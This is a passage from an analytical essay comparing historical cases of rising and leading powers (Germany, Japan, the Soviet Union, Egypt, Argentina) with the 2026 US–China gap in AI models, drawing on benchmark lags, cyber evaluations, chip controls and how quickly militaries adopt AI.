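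| Israel and Iran, 2025 | National destruction | Good for delay, poor for a lasting result | War |

The United States in 1964 was further ahead of China than Germany was of Russia in 1914, so it had less to fear from one new weapon in its rival's hands and could let China gain ground. Germany's lead was small and easily lost, so its generals feared the next few years much more.

The leader's beliefs about the future seem to have mattered more. Moltke thought war was inevitable, so he only had to decide when to fight it. Israeli leaders described an Iraqi bomb in similar terms in 1981, when Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that inaction would have led to another Holocaust. Kennan and Robert Johnson persuaded at least part of the American government that its rival was cautious and that a later war might never come.

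The type of government does not reliably distinguish the states that attacked from those that held back. The two German governments that went to war were authoritarian, but so was the Soviet Union, which held back. Israel and the United States, which carried out the strikes on Iran, are both democracies.

These explanations need caution because the assessments in the table are easier to make once the outcome is known. The German generals were wrong about their chances in 1914. If Germany had kept the peace, historians might now cite the strength of the French army and the risk of British intervention as the obvious reasons it did so.

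Choosing famous cases also makes attacks look more common than they are. Suppose 100 leaders expect to lose an advantage and five of them attack. Historians will probably study all five wars. If they also study ten of the 95 leaders who did not attack, a third of the leaders in their books will have attacked, although the true rate is one in 20. The famous cases of restraint, such as the American plans against China, are mostly ones in which a government came close to acting, so they make leaders seem more tempted to attack than they usually are.

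Even the larger dataset can't entirely avoid this, because it depends on governments opening their archives. An American official described Kennedy's interest in a strike on China in 1964, and the official's words stayed secret for 30 years. In other cases, nobody thought of using force to prevent a change in power. Britain tested its first atomic bomb in 1952, and Fuhrmann considers it unthinkable that the United States would have attacked British facilities to delay it.

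## Have states that were catching up waited until they were nearly level?

Rising states rarely planned around the moment they would catch up, though German, American and Soviet leaders all worried about what a rising rival would do once it had. Germany spent 16 years building a fleet to rival Britain's and never started a war with it. Japan attacked the United States in 1941, when the gap in strength between their navies was as small as Japan expected it to get. The Soviet Union, Egypt and Argentina each launched or approved an attack while they were still well behind the power they had most reason to fear.

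### Tirpitz and the danger zone

A rising state may be strong enough to alarm the leading state before it is strong enough to deter an attack. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German navy office from 1897, called this period the "danger zone". While the German fleet was half built, Britain would have a reason to sink it and could still do so at little risk.

His office explained the plan in a memorandum of February 1900, available in English as *The “Risk Fleet”* in the online document collection GHDI. In it, the office argued that Germany could not threaten British trade because it was too far behind in overseas bases and ships ever to catch up. But Britain had no army able to defend it if its home fleet lost a battle. A German fleet able to take on the home fleet would therefore deter Britain from attacking, even if the German fleet was smaller. The memorandum put Germany's battle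 fleet at one-third the strength of Britain's under the existing naval law, and two-thirds under the amendment then before parliament.

The plan depended on a forecast that Britain would have so many old ships to replace that it could not expand its fleet as fast as Germany could. Tirpitz's office also expected Germany to make up for having fewer ships by training its crews better and keeping a larger share of its fleet in service.

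Many Germans feared that Britain would strike before their fleet was ready. In 1807 the Royal Navy had bombarded Copenhagen and seized neutral Denmark's fleet, and German newspapers often recalled it. The fear had some basis. In 1904 Admiral John Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy, suggested to King Edward VII that Britain "Copenhagen" the German fleet, and the king told him he must be mad. A few months later Arthur Lee, a junior minister at the Admiralty, said in a speech that the navy would get its blow in before the other side had read the declaration of war in the newspapers.

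Britain could keep its naval lead without going to war. In 1909 the government agreed to build eight large battleships in a single year's programme. Agreements with Japan, France and Russia between 1902 and 1907 also let it bring more of its ships home. These steps kept the shift in power slow, and in Fearon's model a slow shift takes away the leader's reason to attack. They also spared Britain a war in which the German army might have overrun France.

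Germany had one unexpected chance to catch up. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so much better than earlier ones that Britain's large stock of older ships lost much of its value. Germany could now compete from a more even start. It built its own dreadnoughts, but by the time the first entered service in 1909, Britain had several.

Tirpitz kept postponing the end of the danger zone. In June 1909 he said it would last another five or six years, until engineers had widened the Kiel Canal for the bigger ships and completed the base at Heligoland. The historian Michael Clemmesen recounts that the delay Tirpitz asked for in December 1912 was partly to finish the same two projects. Clemmesen adds that Fisher and the German leaders both expected Germany to be readier to risk war after the canal reopened in the summer of 1914. War came that summer, but much more because of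 the army's fear of Russia than because of the state of the navy.

By August 1914 Germany's main fleet had about 13 dreadnoughts and Britain's about 20, close to the ratio Tirpitz had promised and Germany had waited for. Reaching it did not keep Britain out of the war or bring on the battle his planners had prepared for. A U.S. Naval Institute article on German naval strategy describes how the planners took for granted that the British would attack at once. Britain instead blockaded Germany from a distance, which made the ratio matter less, and the German fleet spent most of the war in harbour.

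### Japan in 1941

Japanese naval planners also had a target ratio. They wanted 70 per cent of America's battleship tonnage, but the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan only 60 per cent. David Evans and Mark Peattie explain in *Kaigun* (1997) that the planners believed a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack would need to be about 50 per cent stronger than the defender. If Japan had 70 per cent of America's strength, the American fleet would be only 43 per cent stronger.

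By late 1941 Japan had reached its target. *Estimate of the Situation Prior to Outbreak of War*, part of a history that former Japanese officers compiled for the American occupation authorities, gives the navy's figures. The navy put Japan's strength at about 70 per cent of America's, or 75 per cent after allowing for ships unfit for combat. In the Pacific alone, the balance was even more favourable to Japan. The navy credited the American Pacific fleet with 11 battleships and five aircraft carriers, while Japan had ten of each. Japan had about 3,300 aircraft and expected to face no more than 2,600 American ones at first.

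The navy did not expect this to last. In July 1940 Congress had approved a large expansion of the American fleet, and most of the new ships were due from 1943. The United States had more than 1.9 million tons of warships under construction or planned, compared with less than 320,000 tons for Japan.

This table's third column applies a rule that the engineer F. W. Lanchester published in 1916: a force's fighting strength rises with the square of its numbers. The other figures come from the Japanese history.

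| Date | Japan's fleet as a share of America's | Relative fighting strength under Lanchester's rule | Aircraft production forecast, Japanese navy | Aircraft production forecast, United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1941 | 70–75% | 49–56% | – | – |
| 1942 | – | – | 4,000 | 47,900 |
| 1943 | About 50% at best | 25% | 8,000 | 85,000 |
| 1944 | 30% or less | 9% or less | 12,000 | Over 100,000 |

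The ship ratios match the ones historians usually cite. The aircraft forecasts, however, are suspiciously close to what American factories actually built, about 47,800 aircraft in 1942 and 85,900 in 1943. The officers who wrote the history after the war may have used figures that nobody in Tokyo had in 1941.

The speeches it reproduces from November 1941 are better evidence of what Japan's leaders thought. The navy minister, Shimada, said on 1 November that the navy had a very good chance in the early battles but that shortages would begin to have an effect if the war went into a third year. Admiral Nagano, the chief of the naval staff, said three days later that Japan had no sure way to force the United States and Britain to submit, and that nobody could predict whether it would win a war lasting several years.

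On 5 November the army's chief of staff, Sugiyama, told the emperor and his ministers that Japan could not put off the war because it would fall behind in the arms race, especially in aircraft. American defences in the Philippines were improving quickly, and the Allies were learning to work together. (The garrison in Malaya had already grown about eightfold since the war in Europe began.) By spring, fighting would be possible in the north, so Japan might have to face the Soviet Union as well. He asked for an attack in early December, before the weather turned against the landings, and promised to call it off if diplomacy succeeded by midnight on 30 November.

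If Japan had waited, it would also have run short of fuel, even if the ratio of ships had stayed the same. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, the United States froze Japan's assets and cut off its oil. Japan had been buying about four-fifths of its oil from the Americans. Nagano told the emperor at the end of July that stocks would last two years, or 18 months if there was a war.

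Historians can't cleanly separate the effects of the embargo from those of Japan's expected decline at sea. Japan had known since July 1940 that its naval position would get worse, but it waited 17 months to attack, and in that time it bought more American oil and tried to negotiate. The expected decline was therefore probably not enough on its own to make Japan attack. The embargo better explains why Japan felt it had to choose in the autumn of 1941, while the decline explains why it would not spend another year on talks that might fail.

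In the stopping model, one kind of follower expects its odds of winning to peak near parity and then fall. Japan comes closest to this case, but even at the peak its leaders were not confident of winning the whole war. They attacked because they expected their odds to be even worse later and would not accept American terms, which included withdrawing from China.

### Stalin and Korea in 1950

Ten months after the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, North Korea invaded the South with Stalin's approval. The timing suggests that the bomb made him bolder. The Soviet Union had perhaps five bombs in 1950, far from parity with the United States, but Stalin might have thought that a few were enough.

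Weathersby (2002), in *Should We Fear This?*, uses documents from the Russian presidential archive to trace how Stalin decided whether to support a North Korean attack on the South. In March 1949, the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, asked him for permission to attack. Stalin refused because the North's army was not clearly superior, American troops were still in the South, and the United States might intervene if the North broke the agreement that divided the country. He did not object in principle and seems to have been waiting for better conditions.

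American troops left in June. In September Kim proposed a smaller attack to seize the Ongjin peninsula, just south of the border. Stalin refused again, saying it would start a full war for which the North was not ready. The drafts of that decision date from 21 and 23 September, more than three weeks after the Soviet atomic test, so having the bomb had evidently not been enough to change his mind. In late October he was still rebuking his ambassador for allowing North Korean attacks along the border.

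Stalin changed his mind between October 1949 and the end of January 1950, when he told Kim he was ready to help. A Soviet summary of their talks in Moscow that April gives his reasons. The Communists had won the civil war in China, so Chinese troops were free to help Korea, and the United States had not sent its army to stop them. He expected the new alliance between China and the Soviet Union to make the Americans even more hesitant. Information from the United States suggested that the prevailing mood there was against intervening, and he thought the Soviet bomb reinforced that mood.

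Weathersby thinks the information was probably NSC 48, a secret American strategy from December 1949 that left the Asian mainland outside the line the United States meant to defend. Stalin could have learned of it through Donald Maclean, a British diplomat who spied for him. She admits she can't be certain. In an interview for American RadioWorks' *Stalin's Go-ahead*, she again gives more weight to American inaction in China than to the bomb.

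Other historians explain the change differently. Kim (2011), in *Stalin's Korean U-Turn*, stresses the January 1950 treaty talks with China, in which Stalin had to give up strategic privileges there and came away trusting Mao even less. Kim argues that Stalin turned to Korea because his earlier plans for Asia had collapsed. The Wilson Center's *Did Stalin Lure the United States into the Korean War?* presents a letter that implies he meant to use a Chinese intervention in Korea to shift the global balance of power in his favour. But Stalin was explaining himself to worried allies after the United States had intervened, so he had good reason to present a mistake as a plan. The letter's explanation also fits badly with records from before the war. As late as 21 June, he refused to let Soviet personnel sail with the North Korean landing force, in case it gave the Americans a pretext to intervene.

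The bomb is not the main factor in any of these explanations. They also suggest that Stalin distinguished a war in Korea from a direct war with the United States. He was waiting in the sense that he wanted to avoid the direct war until he was stronger. He let Kim go ahead because he thought the Korean war could stay separate from it. If the Korean war went wrong, China would have to send the troops.

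North Korea waited until its army was stronger than the South's before attacking. In March 1949, Stalin noted that the North's army was smaller than the South's. By late February 1950 he had begun to strengthen it, according to documents in a Wilson Center bulletin. That June, the North attacked with about 135,000 soldiers and 150 tanks, while the South had about 98,000 soldiers and no tanks.

The exact date depended on practical concerns. Soviet generals in Pyongyang preferred July, when the troops would be fully equipped, but Kim worried that the plan would leak and that the summer rains would slow his army, so they settled on 25 June. Four days before the attack, Kim reported that the South had learned of it, and Stalin agreed to replace the planned local operation with an assault along the whole border. Weathersby thinks the wider assault made American intervention much more likely, because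 it reminded Western leaders of the German invasions of the Second World War.

That October, with North Korea close to defeat, Stalin urged Mao to send troops. If a big war was inevitable, he wrote, it was better to fight now than in a few years, when Japan would be an American ally again. Weathersby considers this window argument bravado meant to push China into the war. When the Chinese first refused, Stalin told Kim to prepare to evacuate North Korea. Leaders sometimes talk about windows to persuade an ally, so such statements are weak evidence unless the leaders' actions match them.

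### Egypt in 1973

In 1967, Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground and captured the Sinai peninsula. Before the war of October 1973, Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not try to retake the Sinai until it could bomb deep inside Israel and deter Israel from doing the same in return. Israelis later called this theory "the concept". INSS, an Israeli security research institute, summarises it as the belief that Egypt would not start a war it could not win.

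Cohen and Davis write in *Excessive Reliance on Deterrence Theory* (2012) that Israeli and American intelligence agencies had plenty of evidence that an Arab attack was coming, but thought one would be illogical because Israel was militarily superior.

In October 1972 Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, told his generals to plan a limited war with the weapons they had rather than wait for better ones. He dismissed his war minister, who thought the army was not ready. Sadat expected that if the army could cross the Suez Canal and hold on, the shock would break the diplomatic deadlock, so he did not need to reconquer the Sinai. Waiting longer would have given him better aircraft, but it would also have given Israel more time to settle into the Sinai and the superpowers more time to get used to the ceasefire lines.

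The plan made Israel's advantage in the air matter less. Egypt had built a dense belt of Soviet anti-aircraft missiles west of the canal that could protect troops a short way past the east bank. ICT's *The Mossad Did Its Part*, from an Israeli institute that studies terrorism, says the first stage of the attack was to reach only ten kilometres east of the canal. Israel had fewer than 500 soldiers in its strongpoints along the bank, and Egypt sent five infantry divisions against them. Egypt was weaker in a war for the whole Sinai, but it was much stronger in the first few kilometres east of the canal until Israel could mobilise its reserves.

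On 14 October Egyptian tanks advanced beyond their missile cover to relieve pressure on Syria, Egypt's ally. Egypt lost about 250 tanks in a day. Its chances had depended on keeping to its limited aim, and Israeli analysts would have predicted that any larger one would fail.

ICT offers some evidence that Egypt had partly met the conditions in the Israeli theory. In 1972 and 1973 the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, reported that Egypt was acquiring long-range bombers with air-to-surface missiles, as well as Scud missiles that could reach Israeli territory. But on the eve of the war, a source reported that Egypt's new surface-to-surface missiles were not yet operational, according to a document in the Israel State Archives. Twelve Egyptian fighter pilots were still training on the MiG-23 in the Soviet Union, and Sadat refused to bring them home, presumably because recalling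 them would have revealed the plan. If he had been waiting for rough parity in the air, he would have had good reason to wait a little longer.

Historians argue about how far the theory misled Israel. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel’s Surprise in the 1973 War* defends it as the kind of ordinary working assumption any intelligence agency needs. Kipnis (2023) argues that the war did not surprise Israel's leaders. He says they held back from a preemptive attack and from calling up the reserves because of a political decision made long before. If he is right, the theory did less damage than most accounts claim, but it was still wrong about what Egypt was waiting for.

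Sadat chose 6 October because the tides, currents and moonlight suited a crossing of the canal, and because much of the Israeli army would be at home for Yom Kippur. The attack also had to come before winter snow made the Golan Heights difficult for the Syrians.

### Argentina in 1982

If a state that is catching up should wait while its odds are improving, Argentina had an unusually strong case for waiting in 1982. It wanted the Falkland Islands, which Britain had held since 1833. It had ordered 14 Super Étendard strike aircraft and Exocet anti-ship missiles for them from France, but only five of each had arrived. Meanwhile, Britain was cutting its navy. It had agreed to sell one of its two aircraft carriers to Australia and planned to retire the other, although a replacement was nearly ready.

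Sullivan (2017), in *Commanders Guidance and Campaign Planning*, reports that Argentina's military junta at first planned to invade no earlier than 15 May, when winter storms in the South Atlantic would hamper any British response. It invaded on 2 April instead. Sullivan attributes Argentina's defeat partly to its failure to wait for the weapons and the weather, and partly to its failure to lengthen the runway at Port Stanley for modern fighters.

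Accounts differ on how far Argentina brought its invasion forward. In a naval record released by the Argentine government, a commander orders his staff on 23 March to be ready to embark in about 72 hours, which moved the schedule up by some 20 days. Sullivan's abstract gives a figure of six months, which fits the plan's earliest date of 15 May only if the junta expected to invade much later than that.

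Sullivan thinks events forced the junta to hurry. In March, Argentine scrap workers landed on South Georgia, another British-held island, and Britain sent marines to remove them. Bóveda (2019), in *Una fractura cultural* ("A cultural fracture"), thinks the junta used the incident as a pretext. It landed commandos to protect the workers, when it could have taken them home on a navy ship, or let the British expel them and complained to the world. Bóveda also cites a friend of Foreign Minister Nicanor Costa Méndez who recalled discussing in late March whether to exploit the incident to seize the Falklands. Bóveda finds no military or political need to settle the 149-year-old dispute in 1982.

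Both explanations leave the balance of forces out of the decision. Bóveda puts most weight on the ambitions of Admiral Jorge Anaya, the head of the navy, and on politics at home. The economy was in trouble, and he doubts that a popular and secure government would have taken the risk. Anaya did not consult his admirals, who Bóveda thinks would have refused.

The junta also did not expect to have to fight for the islands. Costa Méndez thought a British operation would cost too much, and Argentine diplomats advised that Britain would not respond with force if the invasion caused no British casualties. According to *The Year of the Malvinas*, Anaya's first order to his planner in December 1981 was to take the islands "but not necessarily to keep them". If Britain was not going to fight, Argentina needed only to be stronger than the roughly 70 British marines defending the islands, and the junta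 saw no reason to wait for nine more aircraft.

### What set the date instead of parity

| Follower | Strength compared with the leader | Expected trend | What did most to set the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1900–1914 | From one-third to about two-thirds of Britain's battle fleet | Improving | No naval attack; war came through the crisis on land |
| Japan, 1941 | 70–75% of the American fleet, about level in the Pacific | Getting much worse | The oil embargo, falling odds and the season |
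| Soviet Union and North Korea, 1950 | Far behind the United States; North ahead of South | Improving | Belief that the Americans would stay out, then the army's readiness |
| Egypt, 1973 | Behind in the air; ahead at the canal | Improving slowly | Diplomatic deadlock, then tides and the holiday |
| Argentina, 1982 | Behind Britain; far ahead on the islands | Improving | The South Georgia incident and politics at home |

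Only Japan attacked near parity with the leader because it expected to lose that position. Germany fits the idea of waiting, since Tirpitz tried to avoid war until the fleet was ready. But he wanted the fleet to deter Britain and gain influence, so it isn't clear that he would ever have attacked. Argentina contradicts the idea most clearly, because waiting a year or two would have given it better weapons, better weather and a weaker opponent. Egypt and the Soviet Union didn't wait for overall parity either, although each waited until it or its ally had an advantage where the fighting would start.

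Most of these followers cared less about how strong the leader was than about whether it would fight in time. Suppose a follower is sure to succeed if the leader stays out and has a 20 per cent chance of success if the leader fights. If the follower thinks the leader is 10 per cent likely to fight, its overall chance of success is 92 per cent, and catching up enough to double its chance in a war would raise that only to 94 per cent. If it thinks the leader is 90 per cent likely to fight, the same improvement would raise its overall chance from 28 to 46 per cent. In this example, waiting to catch up adds nine times as much to the chance of success for a follower that expects the leader to fight.

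Stalin and the Argentine junta both wrongly expected the leading power not to fight, and both had recently seen it reduce its commitments. Weathersby thinks Stalin would never have approved the Korean attack if the United States had said clearly that it would defend the South. The junta read Britain's naval cuts as a sign that it was losing interest in the South Atlantic. In both cases, the leading power's apparent willingness to fight had changed more than the balance of power had.

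But firmness does not always make a follower wait. In 1941 the United States showed more commitment in the Pacific by imposing an oil embargo, enlarging its fleet and strengthening its defences in the Philippines. Japan's leaders saw these as reasons to attack before they lost the chance. A warning probably works best on a follower that could accept the existing peace and expects its position to improve with time.

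## How large is the lead in AI, and how soon does it become military power?

By most estimates from 2026, the best Chinese AI models trail the best American ones by four to nine months. The estimates differ partly because evaluators test different skills and partly because they define the lag differently. Nobody has published a comparable figure for the two countries' armed forces.

### What the evaluators found

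Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, combines the results of many tests, or benchmarks, into a single index. It measures China's lag on a given day by how long ago the best American model last scored no higher than the best Chinese model does on that day. Using data up to December 2025, it found that Chinese models had trailed American models by an average of seven months since 2023. The lag was longest, at 14 months, in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed OpenAI's GPT-4, and it never fell below four months.

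In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, had lagged behind closed models by an average of four months since January. People can use closed models only through the developer. Nearly all the leading Chinese models have open weights and the leading American ones are closed, so this comparison usually gives similar results to one between Chinese and American models.

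CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields and a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek 800, on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. With that gap, if GPT-5.5 solved a task half the time, DeepSeek would solve it about 7 per cent of the time. The gap varied widely by subject. DeepSeek came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 in three mathematics competitions, but it solved an estimated 32 per cent of difficult hacking challenges, compared with 71 per cent for GPT-5.5.

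DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only about two months. CAISI's figure is more trustworthy, even though it comes from the government of one of the competitors, because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and kept some of them private. A developer can choose which results to report and can tune its model to public tests.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at cyber skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts open models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best American models from four months earlier. On simulated networks, where an attack takes many steps, it matched a model almost seven months older. AISI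 gives less weight to the second result because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

That same month, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the newest American models in a ranking for front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said the release reset the race overnight. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 well behind the best American models in hacking tests. The two institutes tested whether models could turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's engine into working attacks. The best American models gained full control over what code the target ran in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 never did. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached between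 28 and 29. The institutes did not estimate how many months behind these results put Kimi K3.

By late November 2026 the lead seemed to be growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports Epoch's estimate that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It also suggests that tighter American restrictions could increase the lag to nine months, though that figure is a journalist's projection. On another index of general ability, from Artificial Analysis, the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47, but the company had just changed its tests, which accounts for some of the difference.

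| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 months on average since 2023 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models, general ability | 4 months on average since January |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed models, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
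| Tom's Hardware, November 2026 | Chinese and Western models, projection | Up to 9 months |

### Why one model can have several lags

Seven weeks before that gloomy forecast for China, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence had put the American lead at a record low of 3 per cent, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year, according to the Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. The figure comes from one set of tests, LiveBench, on which the best American model scored 83.4 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 81.1. In April, Caixin Global (2026) gave a similar figure of 2.7 per cent, from Stanford University's annual AI Index. Such percentages are hard to interpret because, when two models already answer most questions correctly, a small difference in their scores can hide a large difference on the hardest tasks, as CAISI's results in mathematics and hacking suggest.

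The lag in months depends on how the evaluator matches a Chinese model to earlier American ones. Scores jump from one release to the next, so there is rarely an American model with exactly the same score as a Chinese one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that an evaluator can use the American model with the next higher score, use the one with the next lower score, or fit a smooth trend through all the American models.

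The choice of which earlier model to compare against can change the estimated lag more than a year of catching up does. When Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, it scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored slightly higher at 153.5, was then five months old. OpenAI's GPT-5, which scored slightly lower at 150, was more than eight months old. A trend line gives an estimate between the two. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the average gap of 8 points between open and closed models in early 2026 is worth about seven months rather than four. OpenAI needed more than eight months to gain 8 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

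All these figures measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, but a follower planning a war would need to know how long it will take to reach the leader's present level. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 at the level American models had reached four months earlier. By then, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had ever seen, and AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will make similar jumps.

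### A constant lag is not a constant gap

The faster AI improves, the wider the capability gap that a given lag leaves. AISI measures cyber skills by the length of the tasks that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, based on how long a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated the doubling time of this length at eight months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026. The table shows how many times longer the leader's tasks would be than the follower's.

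| Lag | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 7 months | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| 10 months | 2.4 | 4.4 | 5.7 |

A follower can therefore be fewer months behind the leader but further behind in capability. If the doubling time fell from eight months to four, a follower would have to halve its lag to keep the ratio between the leader's capability and its own the same. Progress may already be faster than AISI estimated in February, since AISI later found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above both trends. It could not tell whether they marked the start of a new trend.

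The military value of a given capability ratio depends on the task. Suppose the leader's model can handle tasks that take an expert 25 hours and the follower's can handle tasks that take nine. If breaking into a certain network takes 20 hours of expert work, only the leader gets in. If it takes five, both get in, and the leader's extra ability gives it no advantage on that target.

No benchmark measures military power. No one defends the simulated networks, and a model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. None of the tests shows whether an army's staff would trust a model's advice, or whether an air force has enough missiles to hit the targets a model finds. The tests also mostly leave out price, which matters to a force that wants to use AI on a large scale. For tasks that both models always solved, AISI calculated a cost of $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and 28 cents for DeepSeek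 V4 Pro, so the follower could make about 45 attempts for the price of one by the leader.

### How a follower catches up

Some ways of catching up depend on the leader going first. The best known is distillation, in which a laboratory trains its model on the outputs of a better one and gets much of the result without paying for the original research. Anthropic regards distillation as one of the two main reasons Chinese laboratories have stayed close, although several of them deny relying on it. Jeffrey Ding, in ChinAI, lists their dependence on distillation among the Anthropic assumptions he considers unfounded.

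Distillation may also transfer some skills better than others. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse at hacking than at other work. One plausible reason is that American companies block dangerous cyber requests in the versions of their models that they sell, so a rival can collect millions of examples of good web design but few of working attacks. If so, the rival will catch up last in the skills that matter most to its armed forces.

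Spies could close the gap much faster. A model's parameters are stored in a computer file, and whoever steals that file can use the model if they have the chips to run it. No government has publicly confirmed a theft of a frontier model, but American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer in 2024 with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI hardware and software while secretly working with Chinese firms.

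Open weights also help followers catch up, but they help less with the last few months of the gap because the leading American companies keep their best models closed. Chinese laboratories can still build on one another's open models, and Americans can use any that the Chinese release.

Chips are the other main reason in Anthropic's account. American law bars selling the most advanced chips to China, so Chinese firms have smuggled them in or rented them abroad. Prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their best models in data centres in Southeast Asia, which was possible because the rules covered selling chips but not renting time on them. The US Commerce Department has since tightened its rules on such rentals, according to Tom's Hardware, and the maker of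 the GLM models has reportedly delayed new releases as a result.

Chinese laboratories also do original research, with fewer people. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, notes that DeepSeek had only a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, which makes an eight-month lag look impressive. But Qian doubts that China can take the lead by hiring. Of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025, and Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much.

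A follower's reasons to wait depend on how it catches up. One that relies on copying can get close to the leader but not ahead, because it can copy only what the leader has already developed. It resembles the follower whose odds of winning level off, which does best to attack near parity if it attacks at all. A follower whose own research is improving faster than the leader's can hope to overtake the leader, so it has more reason to keep waiting.

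### What could widen the lead

Computing power is America's largest advantage. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Huawei's next chip can do about 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, while Nvidia's newest can do about 50 quadrillion. China generates roughly twice as much electricity as the United States, which helps it run less efficient chips, but Qian argues that the extra electricity can't make up for the shortage of advanced chips.

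So far this large advantage in chips has produced a lead of only months in models. Anthropic says this is because Chinese laboratories get round the controls. If so, closing the loopholes should widen the lead, which may have begun to grow in late 2026. The Bloomberg Intelligence analyst thinks Chinese researchers have become good at making models run well on Chinese hardware. If that is right, the controls will achieve less than Anthropic expects.

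AI that speeds up AI research could widen the gap faster than chips alone. A laboratory with a better model would use it to build the next one sooner, and a laboratory with more chips could run more experiments. The wider gap would be easy to miss in measurements of the lag. Suppose China starts seven months behind, and AI then doubles the speed of American research but speeds up Chinese research by only 50%. After a year, the Americans have made 24 months of progress at the old pace, and the Chinese have made 18. The gap has grown from seven months of progress at the old pace to 13. But the measured lag has fallen slightly, because the Americans are moving so quickly that they passed China's current level only six and a half months ago.

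Copying would limit this effect. Anthropic complains that Chinese laboratories already use American models as tools for their own research. As long as they can do that, China also gets some of the speed-up from each American model.

### Weeks or decades

Anthropic estimates that a new model could change a country's armed forces within weeks, while Ding expects such change to take decades. According to Ding, Anthropic bases its estimate on a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where the cycle of developing and testing weapons has shrunk to weeks. He replies that people have exaggerated how much AI contributes to the drones there. He bases his own view on research into more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies. Electricity, for example, affected armed forces mainly through communications, transport and supply, rather than through dramatic new weapons.

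Ding also draws on a recent experiment at OpenAI, in which three engineers built a software product without writing any of the code themselves. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor work by the AI, and they had to redesign their jobs around supervising it. Ding asks how long a whole army would need to make changes like these. One of his readers objected that he hardly considers that AI might improve enormously in a short time, which would make the older technologies a poor guide.

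The two sides are partly describing different kinds of change. A Ukrainian unit that already has drones, trained pilots and a way of sending out software can load a better program in a week, and Anthropic's figure is plausible for that kind of change. An army that lacks them has to buy the drones, train the pilots and decide who may order an attack, and Ding's history is a plausible guide to that.

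In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2019) add a reason followers in particular may be slow. They argue that modern weapons have become so complex that a state can no longer match them by copying designs or stealing plans, because much of the knowledge lies in the experience of engineers and firms. Before 1914, Germany matched Britain's new battleships within a few years. China had far more access to stolen American data about stealth aircraft, but its J-20 fighter entered service 12 years after the American F-22, and Gilli and Gilli doubt that it performs as well.

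Their argument applies less well to AI models than to the forces that use them. A copied model performs exactly like the original, unlike an aircraft built from a copied design. But the chips that run the model and many of the weapons it might guide are among the most complex products ever made.

Even small differences in the speed of adoption could outweigh the lag in models. If the follower gets a model *L* months after the leader and takes *F* months to field it, while the leader takes *G* months, the follower's lag in fielded capability is *L* + *F* − *G* months.

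| Lag in models | Leader's time to field | Follower's time to field | Follower's lag in fielded capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1 month | 1 month | 7 months |
| 7 months | 24 months | 18 months | 1 month |
| 7 months | 24 months | 36 months | 19 months |
| 7 months | 120 months | 96 months | 17 months ahead |

If Anthropic is right that fielding takes weeks, the lag in models almost entirely determines the lag in military power. But if Ding is right that it takes a decade or more, the lag in models hardly matters, and the better organised military will be ahead.

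### What the two militaries have done so far

In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, directed his department to make the newest models available within 30 days of their public release. American forces also used Claude in their operations in Iran. Both facts support Anthropic's position, at least for office work, planning and intelligence. But staff who have access to a model must still change how they work, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over terms showed that such disputes can disrupt access even to a model already in use.

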